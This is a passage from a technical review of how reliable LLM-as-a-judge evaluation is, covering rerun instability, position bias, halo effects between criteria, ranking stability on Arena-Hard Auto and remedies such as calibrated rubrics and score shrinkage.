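These results compare models' average scores across different tasks, not scores on several criteria for the same answer. A model that is good at both jokes and scientific ideas can still write an accurate answer in poor style. If the correlations Feuer and colleagues reported in 2025 were between model averages, the general factor makes it more plausible that much of the overlap they found was real. It is much weaker evidence about the 0.81 in GPT-4o's single judgments.

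Beaty and colleagues also found that creativity is more general in language models than in people. On five tasks that both groups completed, Cronbach's alpha across the tasks was 0.64 for models and 0.42 for humans. The scores came from statistical measures of novelty and diversity, so a judge's halo effect doesn't explain the difference. This complicates the use of human writing as a baseline, because if models' strengths are more correlated than people's, an accurate judge could find more overlap between criteria in models' answers than in student essays.

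### Where the evidence conflicts

The two studies of SummEval seem to disagree. Hu and colleagues found that, for most pairs of the four criteria, GPT-3.5's scores correlated much more highly than the human experts' did. In some cases, its scores on one criterion matched the experts' scores on a different criterion better than they matched the experts' scores on the same one, which violates Campbell and Fiske's second requirement. In the other study, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did.

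Newer judges may be better at keeping to the criterion they are scoring. Another difference is that GPT-3.5 wrote an analysis before each score, and Hu and colleagues noticed that this analysis sometimes discussed other criteria. Gemma and Qwen gave a score immediately, with no written analysis in which they could do the same.

The choice of statistic could also explain some of the disagreement. The low fluency scores from Gemma and Qwen would lower Krippendorff's alpha, which the 2026 study used, but not the Pearson correlations that Hu and colleagues used. Calculating Pearson correlations for the newer judges would show how much of the improvement is real.

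The human comparisons and the results from the edited texts don't necessarily conflict. Hu and colleagues' annotators could tell that a false statement shouldn't affect fluency, but people who know this may still give lower fluency scores to texts that annoy them. Judges could therefore let a flaw in one criterion substantially lower their scores on others and still be no worse than human raters. To find out, researchers would have to give human raters the original and edited texts separately and compare the drop in their scores on the other criteria with the drop in the judges' scores.

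The data for a first test on Arena-Hard Auto may already exist. In a 2024 experiment, Feuer and colleagues inserted factual errors into answers. If they kept the scores for each criterion, they could check whether style scores fell along with correctness scores. A clear drop in style scores would be direct evidence of a halo effect on this benchmark, provided that the edits didn't change the writing style.

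## Does a stable ranking show that the verdicts behind it are sound?

A stable ranking shows that a judge's random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of prompts. It doesn't show that individual verdicts would stay the same on a rerun, and it can't reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time.

In 2025, Feuer and colleagues made the stronger claim that Arena-Hard Auto's scoring method itself hides uncertainty by turning noisy judgments into a clean ranking. Their evidence for this is weak, but later experiments show that an aggregate score can stay steady even when the verdicts behind it change a lot.

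### Does the scoring method hide uncertainty?

For GPT-4o-mini, converting the judgments into scores for whole models raises the linear R² from 0.70 to 0.998 and the polynomial R² from 0.74 to 1.000. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the conversion creates an "illusion of robust ordering".

They blame forced transitivity. The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a single strength, so it puts the models in one consistent order even if the judge's preferences form a cycle. They support this with two papers on Elo ratings. By their account, *Elo Uncovered* (2023) found that language models' ratings are volatile and depend on the order of the comparisons, and *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proved that ratings depend on who plays whom when preferences aren't transitive.

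The order of the judgments doesn't affect Arena-Hard Auto's ratings, because the benchmark fits all the judgments at once instead of updating the ratings after every game, as chess-style Elo does.

Forced transitivity can't explain the jump in R² either. A cycle needs at least three models that have all played one another, but every candidate plays only the baseline, so the judgments contain no cycles for the fit to remove. Transitivity is assumed only when someone uses the ranking to predict that the third-placed model would beat the fifth-placed one head to head, which the benchmark never tests. If preferences are non-transitive, a different baseline could also produce a different ranking.

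A simpler explanation for the jump is averaging. Suppose a judge's verdicts have a variance of 1. Differences between models account for 0.10, and the criterion scores predict that part perfectly. The criterion scores also predict another 0.20 that varies from prompt to prompt. The remaining 0.70 is unexplained and unrelated between prompts. On single verdicts, R² is 0.30. Averaging over 500 prompts divides everything except the differences between models by 500, so for the averages

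$$R^2 = \frac{0.10 + 0.20/500}{0.10 + 0.90/500} \approx 0.986$$

Averages are more predictable than single verdicts because they contain less random error, which is the reason for using 500 prompts. This predictability is legitimate and involves no Elo step.

The polynomial R² of 1.000 is probably meaningless. Feuer and colleagues label this result "Arena Hard Auto Rankings", and a ranking has one entry per model, so the regression presumably has one data point for each of the 10 to 12 models in a set. A polynomial with 21 coefficients would fit so few points exactly.

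The linear result is more informative. With eleven models, five meaningless predictors would produce an R² of 0.5 on average, but correcting for the number of predictors lowers the linear fit's R² only from 0.998 to 0.996. Models' average criterion scores therefore nearly determine their overall scores.

Feuer and colleagues also describe the R² of 0.998 as near-perfect ranking stability. But it comes from a single run, so it can't show whether a rerun would produce the same ranking.

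### Which errors does averaging remove?

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used 350,000 judgments to separate the errors that shrink with more prompts from those that don't. With $N$ prompts, $J$ judges and $T$ runs, the error variance of a system's score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{V_{\text{both}}}{J} + \frac{V_{\text{rerun}}}{JT}\right) + \frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{J}$$

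The four variances cover systems doing better on some prompts than others ($V_{\text{prompt}}$), judges favouring a system on particular prompts ($V_{\text{both}}$), variation between reruns ($V_{\text{rerun}}$), and judges favouring some systems across all prompts ($V_{\text{judge}}$). Adding prompts shrinks every term except the $V_{\text{judge}}$ term. If a judge favours one model's style on every prompt, its scores will favour that model as much over 5,000 prompts as over 500.

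A single judge's reliability has a ceiling, however many prompts are used. Anand measures reliability as the share of the variance in systems' scores that would carry over to other prompts and judges. When six current judges rated single answers from 0 to 5, the ceiling for one judge was 0.918 on Arena-Hard's prompts and 0.798 on MT-Bench's.

Pairwise comparison did much better, with a ceiling of 0.986. That estimate comes from only 11 systems and four judges, and the systems are easy to tell apart because they range from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.4-mini. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was still at least 0.954.

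These figures measure agreement between judges, not accuracy. A bias that all the judges share counts as a real difference between the systems, so even a reliability of 1 wouldn't show that the verdicts are correct.

### Rerunning the same judge

Yorke measured how much verdicts vary when the inputs stay the same. The experiment used fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini (the candidate) and o3-mini (the baseline) to 500 Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts. Yorke chose these two models because their published head-to-head score is close to 50%. GPT-4.1 judged each pair of answers in both orders. It ran at temperature zero, which should make a model always choose the most probable word, although hosted models still vary a little.

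Yorke converted each verdict into a number from −2 (baseline significantly better) to 2 (candidate significantly better) and averaged the numbers from the two orders. A positive average counts as a win for the candidate, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. The aggregate score is 50 plus 25 times the mean of these averages over all prompts.

Three runs of the default setup on the same day gave the candidate scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Test–retest disagreement, the share of outcomes that change on a rerun, was 21.2% (95% interval 18.4% to 24.1%).

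The score stayed steady because the changes nearly cancelled. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in the candidate's favour and 49 in the baseline's. If each change had been one point on the scale from −2 to 2, the score would have moved by only 0.35 points, compared with 5.3 if all 105 had gone in the same direction. It actually moved by 1.2 points, because changes differ in size and some verdicts became stronger or weaker without changing the winner. Chance could easily produce an imbalance of 7, since 105 coin flips typically give a difference of about 10 between heads and tails.

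Most of the changes that make up the 21.2% were moves into or out of a tie. Only 2.0% of all prompts switched from one winner to the other. Changes were also concentrated on close calls. Yorke measured closeness by the size of each prompt's average score in a separate run.

| Size of average score | Outcomes that changed on a rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
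| 2 | 5.5% |

The rule for combining the two orders accounts for a little of the disagreement. When one order gives a tie and the other a slight preference, the average is 0.5, which counts as a win. Treating these cases as ties lowers the disagreement only to 19.3%.

Other judges are steadier. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on answers from ten models. On the original Arena-Hard prompts, two runs gave different verdicts 5.2% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of comparisons, and on those, any two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time.

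Several differences between the experiments could explain why Yorke's figure is so much higher. Ayyagari's ten models were compared with GPT-4-0314, which current models usually beat easily, so there were probably fewer close comparisons. Each of Yorke's outcomes also combines two verdicts, either of which can change. Yorke suggests that output format may matter most, because GPT-4.1 was about as consistent as Ayyagari's judges when it gave only a label. But Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation before each verdict, so format alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

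### Changing the instructions or the judge

Yorke also tested whether similar scores can hide the effects of different instructions. The eight setups combined three choices:

- **Criteria:** Arena-Hard's own, or a version that puts accuracy first and doesn't ask the judge to write its own answer.
- **Output:** reasoning followed by a verdict, or the verdict label alone. With Arena-Hard's criteria, the label-only version also drops the instruction to correct mistakes and the request for the judge's own answer.
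- **Task description:** none, or a sentence saying that the task is coding assistance, which is wrong for the 247 mathematics prompts.

Two setups would disagree on some prompts even if the instructions had no effect, because each disagrees with itself. Yorke therefore subtracts the average of their test–retest disagreements:

$$\text{Excess} = F(c, c_0) - \frac{F_c + F_{c_0}}{2}$$

Here $F(c, c_0)$ is the share of outcomes that differ between setup $c$ and the default, and $F_c$ and $F_{c_0}$ are the shares that change when each setup is rerun. For the accuracy-first criteria, the formula gives 26.9 − (19.3 + 21.2)/2, or about 6.7 percentage points.

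| Setup | Changed on a rerun | Score change from default | Outcomes that differ from default | Excess (points) | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.2% | – | – | – | 18.5% |
| Coding description | 17.7% | +0.47 | 23.3% | 3.8 | 18.2% |
| Accuracy first | 19.3% | −0.49 | 26.9% | 6.7 | 21.1% |
| Accuracy first, description | 19.3% | −0.35 | 28.2% | 7.9 | 19.3% |
| Label only | 5.6% | −4.09 | 41.6% | 28.2 | 43.5% |
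| Label only, description | 7.0% | −3.52 | 37.7% | 23.6 | 41.0% |
| Accuracy first, label only | 2.0% | −3.96 | 46.6% | 35.0 | 52.7% |
| Accuracy first, label only, description | 3.4% | −3.71 | 44.3% | 32.0 | 50.6% |

The accuracy-first criteria are the clearest example of a real effect despite a stable score. They moved the score by half a point, well within the margin of error, but changed more outcomes than reruns do. The effect is modest, because reruns alone account for about three-quarters of the differences from the default.

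The coding description had an even smaller effect, and most of it came from mathematics prompts. On coding prompts, where the description is accurate, the excess was an estimated 2.2 points and could be zero.

The label-only setup changed far more outcomes, mainly by producing ties. Compared with the default, 31.4% of prompts became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties and 4.0% switched winner. This disagreement exceeds the two setups' average test–retest disagreement by 28.2 points, partly because the label-only judge is more consistent. For example, if the default calls a prompt a win in half its runs and a tie in the other half, while the label-only judge always calls it a tie, they differ half the time. Their average test–retest disagreement is only 25%, so the excess is 25 points. Subtracting the default's test–retest disagreement alone lowers the label-only setup's measured excess to 20.5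 points.

Changing the judge had larger effects than changing the criteria. In an earlier experiment in May 2026, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with two other judges under the default instructions:

| Replacement judge | Score change | Outcomes changed | Winner switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.18 points | 38.3% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.97 points | 35.0% | 8.5% |

Gemini and GPT-4.1 produced almost the same score but differed on nearly two in five outcomes, 19 percentage points more than when Yorke reran GPT-4.1 in August. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.44 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, 0.55 between GPT-4.1 and Claude, and 0.76 between runs of GPT-4.1.

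These comparisons are less controlled than the eight setups. Yorke ran each replacement judge only once, the generation settings differed, and Gemini had its internal reasoning switched off.

### Judges that repeat the same errors

Repeatable verdicts can still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and measured both repeatability and position bias for 16 of them. Two judges were almost perfectly repeatable on MT-Bench but strongly biased by answer position. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 (1 means identical verdicts in every run), yet answers in one position won about 69% of its comparisons, even though every answer appeared in both positions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and about 63%.

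This is the ordinary difference between reliability and validity, though Norman and colleagues call it a paradox. They found the combination in only 2 of the 16 judges.

Arena-Hard Auto has the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders, which cancels position bias in the aggregate score but doesn't recover the lost information. If position decides both verdicts on a prompt, they provide no evidence about which answer is better.

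If the order of the answers isn't swapped, position bias can be larger than the differences researchers want to detect. In Anand's pairwise experiment, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, while the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points. The advantage of coming first varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so it could also change their ranking. In Ayyagari's main experiment, the candidate's answer always came second, so a ranking that stays the same over ten runs could contain the same position bias in all ten.

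Agreement with human verdicts is a better test than repeatability, but the result depends on how researchers treat ties. On MT-Bench comparisons where the human experts picked a winner, Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with them 79% to 85% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can explain only part of this gap, because with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out and kappa seems to include. If so, these judges are fairly good at picking the winner when there is one and much worse at recognising a tie, which would fit the instability near ties in Yorke's experiment.

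A judge's accuracy on one benchmark also doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench, which records experts' preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers.

Upgrading the judge doesn't reliably fix its errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2 as judges of answers with human labels. Only two of 18 single-step upgrades produced a statistically robust gain in accuracy, and both were from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter version to its 4-billion-parameter version. On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, that upgrade raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points from the previous release.

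Stronger judges were less biased, but they still changed some verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%. The newest release, MiniMax-M2.7, was at the top of that range, at 14.7%.

Yang and colleagues also show why running a judge several times doesn't make it much more accurate. They had the smallest Qwen3 model judge each LLMBar pair several times and took the majority verdict. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The model made mostly the same mistakes each time, so voting corrected few of them.

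### What can a stable aggregate score support?

A stable score is good evidence that one system beats another according to a particular judge and setup, if the gap is clearly larger than the variation between runs. In Ayyagari's experiment, none of the ten models switched between beating the baseline and losing to it in any rerun of any judge. Ayyagari also chose 15 pairs of models with an expected winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 14 of these pairs the same way in all ten runs, including two in which it ranked the model expected to lose higher.

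The result can depend on the judge. The judges consistently named different winners for three of the 15 pairs. In one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked its own answers above those of Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges preferred Qwen's. This could be self-preference, but a length limit had cut off some answers, and the judges may have differed in how they treated those.

Yorke's results show how easily the winner can change when two models are close. GPT-4.1 mini was ahead of o3-mini in all three default runs but in none of the eight label-only runs, where it scored 49.3 to 50.0. Arena-Hard's own scoring, which weights strong preferences more heavily and controls for style, gave GPT-4.1 mini 48.0 in the May run, with an interval from 46.3 to 50.3. Rerunning only the default setup would show a steady lead without revealing that it depends on the instructions and the scoring rule.

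Anand estimates that a win-rate gap must be about 10 percentage points to be reliably detectable with one judge and 500 prompts. Of the 53 published improvements, 37 fall below the thresholds for benchmarks of this kind. The estimate is high mainly because it allows for the choice of judge. With unlimited prompts, the formula would still give $1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.0011}$, or about 9.2 points. The variance of 0.0011 comes from only four judges, so the exact threshold is uncertain. A much smaller gap can be repeatable with the same judge but may disappear with another.

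On a crowded leaderboard, a model's exact rank is uncertain even when its score is stable. When Yorke entered the three default runs into Arena-Hard's published leaderboard, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28, because several neighbouring models were within about two points of it.

A judge that rarely changes its verdicts can still produce an unstable ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5, the steadiest judge in Ayyagari's study, changed only 0.13% of its verdicts, but the top five models in its ranking changed in at least 36% of comparisons between runs because the fifth and sixth were almost tied. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed far more verdicts, but its top three and top five stayed the same in all ten runs.

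Most of the uncertainty about the order of neighbouring models comes from the choice of prompts, not from the judge. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on Arena-Hard were too close to separate statistically. Ayyagari estimates that the same six would remain unresolved even if the judge never varied. A ranking that repeats perfectly on the same 500 prompts might therefore change on another 500. The number of unresolved pairs also depends on how close in ability the chosen models are.

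A stable aggregate score provides almost no support for using single verdicts as labels, for example to train another model on which of two answers is better. One of Yorke's prompts was a programming problem with three worked examples, so Yorke could run both submissions against them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three, and o3-mini's passed all three. The default judge recorded a decisive win for the failing program in May and reversed its verdict in August. On three other prompts, both answers passed Yorke's checks, but the winner varied between setups. Four prompts are too few to show how common such cases are.

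Choosing a more repeatable judge solves only part of this problem. Haiku 4.5 was by far the most repeatable judge in Ayyagari's experiment, but it matched the correct verdict on JudgeBench only 83% of the time in Norman and colleagues' tests.

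## Which changes to rubric, judge and reporting help?

Researchers have proposed many remedies for unreliable judges, but they usually test each one against a single type of failure. A change that makes a judge more consistent may not improve its agreement with people, and a formula that ties the verdict to the criterion scores can't correct errors in those scores.

### More detailed criteria and finer scales

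Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested whether detailed instructions and longer scales make judges steadier. Item response theory is a branch of statistics that test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In this study, the texts take the place of students, and four versions of the judge's prompt take the place of questions. One version is the original, and the others contain typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. The graded response model then assumes that

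$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_p(\theta_j - b_{pk})}}$$

Here $Y_{pj}$ is the score that text $j$ gets under prompt version $p$, and $\theta_j$ is the text's latent quality. The threshold $b_{pk}$ is the quality at which a text has a 50% chance of scoring at least $k$, and $a_p$ is how sharply the judge separates better texts from worse ones. If $a_p = 2$ and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0, a text of quality 0.5 has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4.

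Choi and colleagues derive two measures from the fitted model. Marginal reliability, $\rho$, is the share of the variance in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and they accept values of at least 0.7. Prompt consistency, $C_V$, measures how much the variation in quality among texts with the same score changes across the four prompt versions. It is the standard deviation of that variation across the versions, divided by its mean, and should be at most 0.10. Both measures use only the judge's own scores, so $\theta$ is quality as measured by that judge, and a judge that always scored longer texts higher could pass both tests.

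None of the seven judges passed on every criterion. Choi and colleagues then tried changing the prompts on TopicalChat, a set of dialogues that judges had rated on two- and three-point scales. More detailed instructions lowered GPT-4o's average $C_V$ from 0.23 to 0.12 but barely changed Llama 4 Scout's (0.29 to 0.28). Adding a request for written reasoning lowered Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.16 to 0.06 but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.15 to 0.33. The average over all seven judges went from 0.16 to 0.17 with reasoning, although Choi and colleagues describe it as a further improvement.

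Detailed instructions left $\rho$ at about 0.71, but changing the scale had a larger effect. On the three criteria with three-point scales, moving to five points raised average $\rho$ from 0.80 to 0.93, and seven points also gave 0.93. Some of that gain is mechanical, because a five-point score can carry more information about quality than a three-point one.

It is less clear which scale produces the best agreement with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the best agreement on a scale from 0 to 5, though the result varied by benchmark. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), switching from three levels to yes or no raised agreement by about 0.20, to between 0.72 and 0.76, measured by macro F1, an average accuracy score over the possible labels. Random guessing would score about 0.33 with three equally common labels and 0.50 with two, so much of the gain may come from having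 fewer labels.

### Does a clearer rubric bring judges closer to people?

The best recent test, *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), suggests that greater agreement between judges needn't bring their scores closer to human scores. The study used disagreement between judges to find unclear parts of a rubric. Five current judges, from Claude Opus 5.5 to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, applied each clause to a set of development examples. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human scores. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before collecting the results.

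On SummEval's news summaries, rewriting the contested clauses raised Krippendorff's alpha between the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, but their rank correlation with experts didn't detectably change (−0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021). The judges had converged on a reading of the rubric that was no closer to the experts'. On HealthBench and a set of dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved by the planned standard.

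Examples that people have scored may work better, at least for some judges. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had judges rate each criterion in a separate call, with and without extra context and three scored essays. On one set of student essays, these additions raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human raters by 0.05 to 0.11 on all five criteria, but Llama 3.1 70B's correlations stayed the same or fell by up to 0.04. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that longer guidelines helped when judges gave one overall score, while short keyword prompts usually did better for separate criteria.

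A designer therefore can't assume that a longer rubric is better. One clear advantage of scored examples over rewording the rubric is that they show the judge how strict the human raters were.

### Locked rubrics, quotations and calibration

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, combine several remedies in a system called RULERS. It works in three stages:

1. A language model turns the written rubric into a fixed checklist, with descriptions of the score levels and rules about evidence. The system saves this version and uses it unchanged for every text.
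2. The judge marks each checklist item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), and quotes sentences as evidence. A program checks that the quotations really appear in the text. It then averages the items for each criterion and converts the average into a criterion score.
3. A regression trained on 200 human-scored examples combines the criterion scores and other signals into one number, $z$. The system then matches the distribution of these numbers to the distribution of human scores.

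The matching step is

$$\hat{y} = F_Y^{-1}(F_Z(z))$$

where $F_Z(z)$ is the share of calibration examples with a value of at most $z$, and $F_Y^{-1}$ finds the human score at the same position. If a text's $z$ is higher than 80% of the calibration values, it gets the score at the 80th percentile of the human scores. This corrects a judge that is too harsh, or one that gives almost everything a 3.

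The researchers tested RULERS on argumentative essays (ASAP 2.0), summaries (SummHF), essays by English learners (DREsS) and short texts generated from data (WebNLG). They measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more heavily. RULERS had the highest agreement in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and judge. The competing methods had no calibration in that comparison, so the results below, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, are more informative.

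| Method | ASAP 2.0 | SummHF | DREsS | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| One overall score, calibrated | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| RULERS without a locked rubric | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| RULERS without quoted evidence | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| RULERS without distribution matching | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

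Calibration helps a plain judge on every dataset, but RULERS still does much better than the calibrated plain judge on both sets of essays. On summaries, its lead is within the margin of error, and with only 100 calibration examples it does worse than the calibrated judge (0.34 against 0.37).

Removing any one component lowered agreement on all four datasets, but most of these drops are also within the margin of error. None of the ablations removes the regression, which may be the most important component. In RULERS, the regression can learn from human scores how much weight to give each criterion, whereas for the plain judge its only input is the final score. Some of RULERS' lead on essays may therefore come from these learned weights and not from locking the rubric or checking quotations. Giving the regression a simpler judge's criterion scores would test this.

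Quotations also help because a person can check them. But a genuine quotation doesn't prove that the judge interpreted it correctly, and the judge has nothing to quote when a response omits something.

RULERS also includes an instruction not to give every criterion the same score unless the judge can justify it. This could reduce halo or make the judge invent differences. Hong and colleagues measured agreement only on overall scores, so their results don't show which it does. The method also needs human-scored examples for each new task, which Arena-Hard Auto doesn't have.

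### Calculating the verdict with a formula

The simplest cure for low schematic adherence is to stop asking the judge for an overall verdict. The benchmark can calculate one from the criterion scores:

$$o = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j f_j$$

A regression on the same scores then recovers the weights exactly, with an R² of 1. This holds whatever the scores measure, even if the judge scores all five criteria by length alone, which would make the scores neither valid nor distinct.

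A formula can even make overlap between criteria more harmful, because qualities that overlap count several times. The correlations in GPT-4o's single judgments on Arena-Hard Auto, from the 2024 factor analysis, show by how much. Suppose a benchmark gave all five criteria equal weight and their scores had equal variance. A criterion's share of the variance in the total is its covariance with the total, divided by the total's variance:

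| Criterion | Weight | Share of variance in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 20% | 29% |
| Completeness | 20% | 27% |
| Style | 20% | 26% |
| Safety | 20% | 15% |
| Conciseness | 20% | 4% |

Conciseness would have a fifth of the weight but almost no influence on the overall score, partly because it correlates negatively with completeness and style. Safety would in practice count for less than 15%, because its scores rarely differ.

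Unequal spread has a similar effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can correctly tell whether each criterion is satisfied and still give the criteria unequal influence. If meeting the correctness criterion raises its score from 0.2 to 0.9, and meeting the style criterion raises its score only from 0.5 to 0.6, correctness counts seven times as much as style even when the two have equal weights.

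Equal weights can also produce absurd verdicts. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), an answer that names the wrong capital of France beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Better weights would prevent this, but they may not help much in general. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criterion judgments fixed and varied only the method of combining them, and no method gave a consistent improvement.

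### Formulas and checklists against overall verdicts

Hong and colleagues compared one overall score with two simpler, uncalibrated methods. Adding up separate criterion scores agreed with people better than the overall score did in 11 of 16 combinations, and a yes-or-no checklist did so in 9. The results varied a lot by task. With GPT-4o-mini, adding up criterion scores raised agreement from 0.46 to 0.56 on argumentative essays but lowered it from 0.33 to 0.09 on summaries. On two of the datasets, the comparison favours methods that add up scores, because the human overall score is itself a sum of criterion scores.

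The formula used to compare essays also matters. Huynh and colleagues used Pareto dominance and found that such conservative rules tended to lower agreement. Under this rule, an essay with better ideas but slightly worse spelling doesn't beat its rival, although a human rater might clearly prefer it.

The judge can also fill in a checklist before choosing its own verdict. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* with eight models and six ways of writing checklists. They also tried using the checklist only where repeated verdicts disagreed. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 cases for pairwise comparisons, but in none when judges scored single answers. The method doesn't guarantee adherence, since the judge can still choose a verdict that doesn't follow from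 its checklist.

What the checklist covers can matter more than whether there is one. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had judges decide whether a reference text fully supported an answer, partly supported it or didn't support it. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported. The judge either considered the answer as a whole, checked each claim in the answer, or checked whether the answer covered each claim in the reference. GPT-4.1's accuracy was as follows:

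| Dataset | Difference between answers | Whole answer | Answer's claims | Reference's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | False claims | 96.8% | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| ASQA | Missing content | 72.0% | 56.5% | 93.3% |
| QAMPARI | Missing content | 99.8% | 92.8% | 99.5% |

Checking an answer's claims did badly on ASQA because it can't detect what the answer leaves out. Checking the reference's claims did very well there, partly because Zhang had made the incomplete answers by including only half of the reference's content. On 60 examples that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard of completeness, checking the answer's claims beat judging the answer as a whole.

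Separate scores are still useful for diagnosis. In one test from *Autorubric* (2026), a paper on a software framework for rubric scoring, recall (the share of true cases found) was 0.70 for brevity but 0.14 for verbosity. An overall score would have hidden this difference. The paper also warns that "consistency cannot establish construct validity", which applies equally to a formula.

### Limiting bias with shrinkage and noise

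In their 2026 paper, Feuer and colleagues propose bias-bounded evaluation, which changes the scores after the judge has finished. It promises that a random disturbance, such as reformatting an answer, will rarely change the published scores by more than a chosen amount:

$$P\left(\lVert M(D) - M(D') \rVert_2 > \tau\right) \le \delta$$

$D$ is the set of answers, $D'$ is the same set with one answer disturbed, and $M$ turns a set of answers into the list of published scores. The distance between $M(D)$ and $M(D')$ exceeds $\tau$ with probability at most $\delta$. The guarantee covers only the kind of disturbances the researchers measured and others with no larger effect.

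The method first estimates $\Delta$, the typical distance that the disturbance moves the raw scores. It then shrinks every score $x$ towards a centre $\mu$, giving $cx + (1 - c)\mu$, and adds random noise from a bell curve. For $d$ scores, the noise may have a standard deviation of up to

$$\sigma_{\max} = \frac{\tau - c\,\Delta\sqrt{2/\delta}}{\sqrt{2\left(d + 2\sqrt{d \ln(2/\delta)} + 2\ln(2/\delta)\right)}}$$

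The numerator must be positive, which limits $c$. The more a disturbance moves the scores, the more the method has to shrink them.

This formula gives the most noise the guarantee can tolerate. The paper notes that less noise makes the scores more useful, and the guarantee would hold with none, because by Markov's inequality the probability that the shrunken scores move by more than $\tau$ is at most $c^2\Delta^2/\tau^2$, which is already below $\delta/2$ when the formula's numerator is positive. Shrinkage alone therefore limits the bias, and the noise only adds random error.

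But shrinkage reduces real differences by the same factor as bias. Suppose two models score 40 and 60, and a formatting bias is worth 5 points. Shrinking the scores to a tenth of their distance from 50 gives 49 and 51, with a bias of 0.5. The bias is still a quarter of the gap, and it can still reverse the order of the same pairs of models. Setting $c$ to 0 would satisfy the guarantee, but every model would get the same score.

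With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the adjusted scores kept 61% to 99% correlation with the original rankings on Arena-Hard Auto, and most combinations of judge and bias exceeded 80%. The adjustment therefore preserved much of the original order, but these figures don't show that it removed bias. The original rankings contain whatever bias the judge had, and unadjusted scores would have 100% correlation with them.

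The guarantee also covers a change to only one answer, since that is how $D$ and $D'$ differ. A model with a distinctive style shows that style in all 500 answers. If style moves each answer's score by the same typical amount, the total distance is $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22, times as large as for a single answer.

### Shrinking an unexplained residual

The guarantee is weakest for schematic adherence, because the theorem doesn't apply to the sensitivity Feuer and colleagues use there, $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$. They compute it from a regression on one set of judgments, with no disturbance to compare against. It measures how badly a formula predicts verdicts, not how far scores move when something irrelevant changes.

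For GPT-4o-mini, this sensitivity is 0.51. Using it directly as $\Delta$ with the settings above would require shrinking the scores to less than 7% of their spread, so a 4-point range would become less than 0.3 points. (The paper's list of settings gives $\tau$ as 0.05 instead of 0.5, which would make the limit ten times stricter.) Yet GPT-4o-mini's unexplained variance could come from sensible changes in weighting, tie-breaking or rounding.

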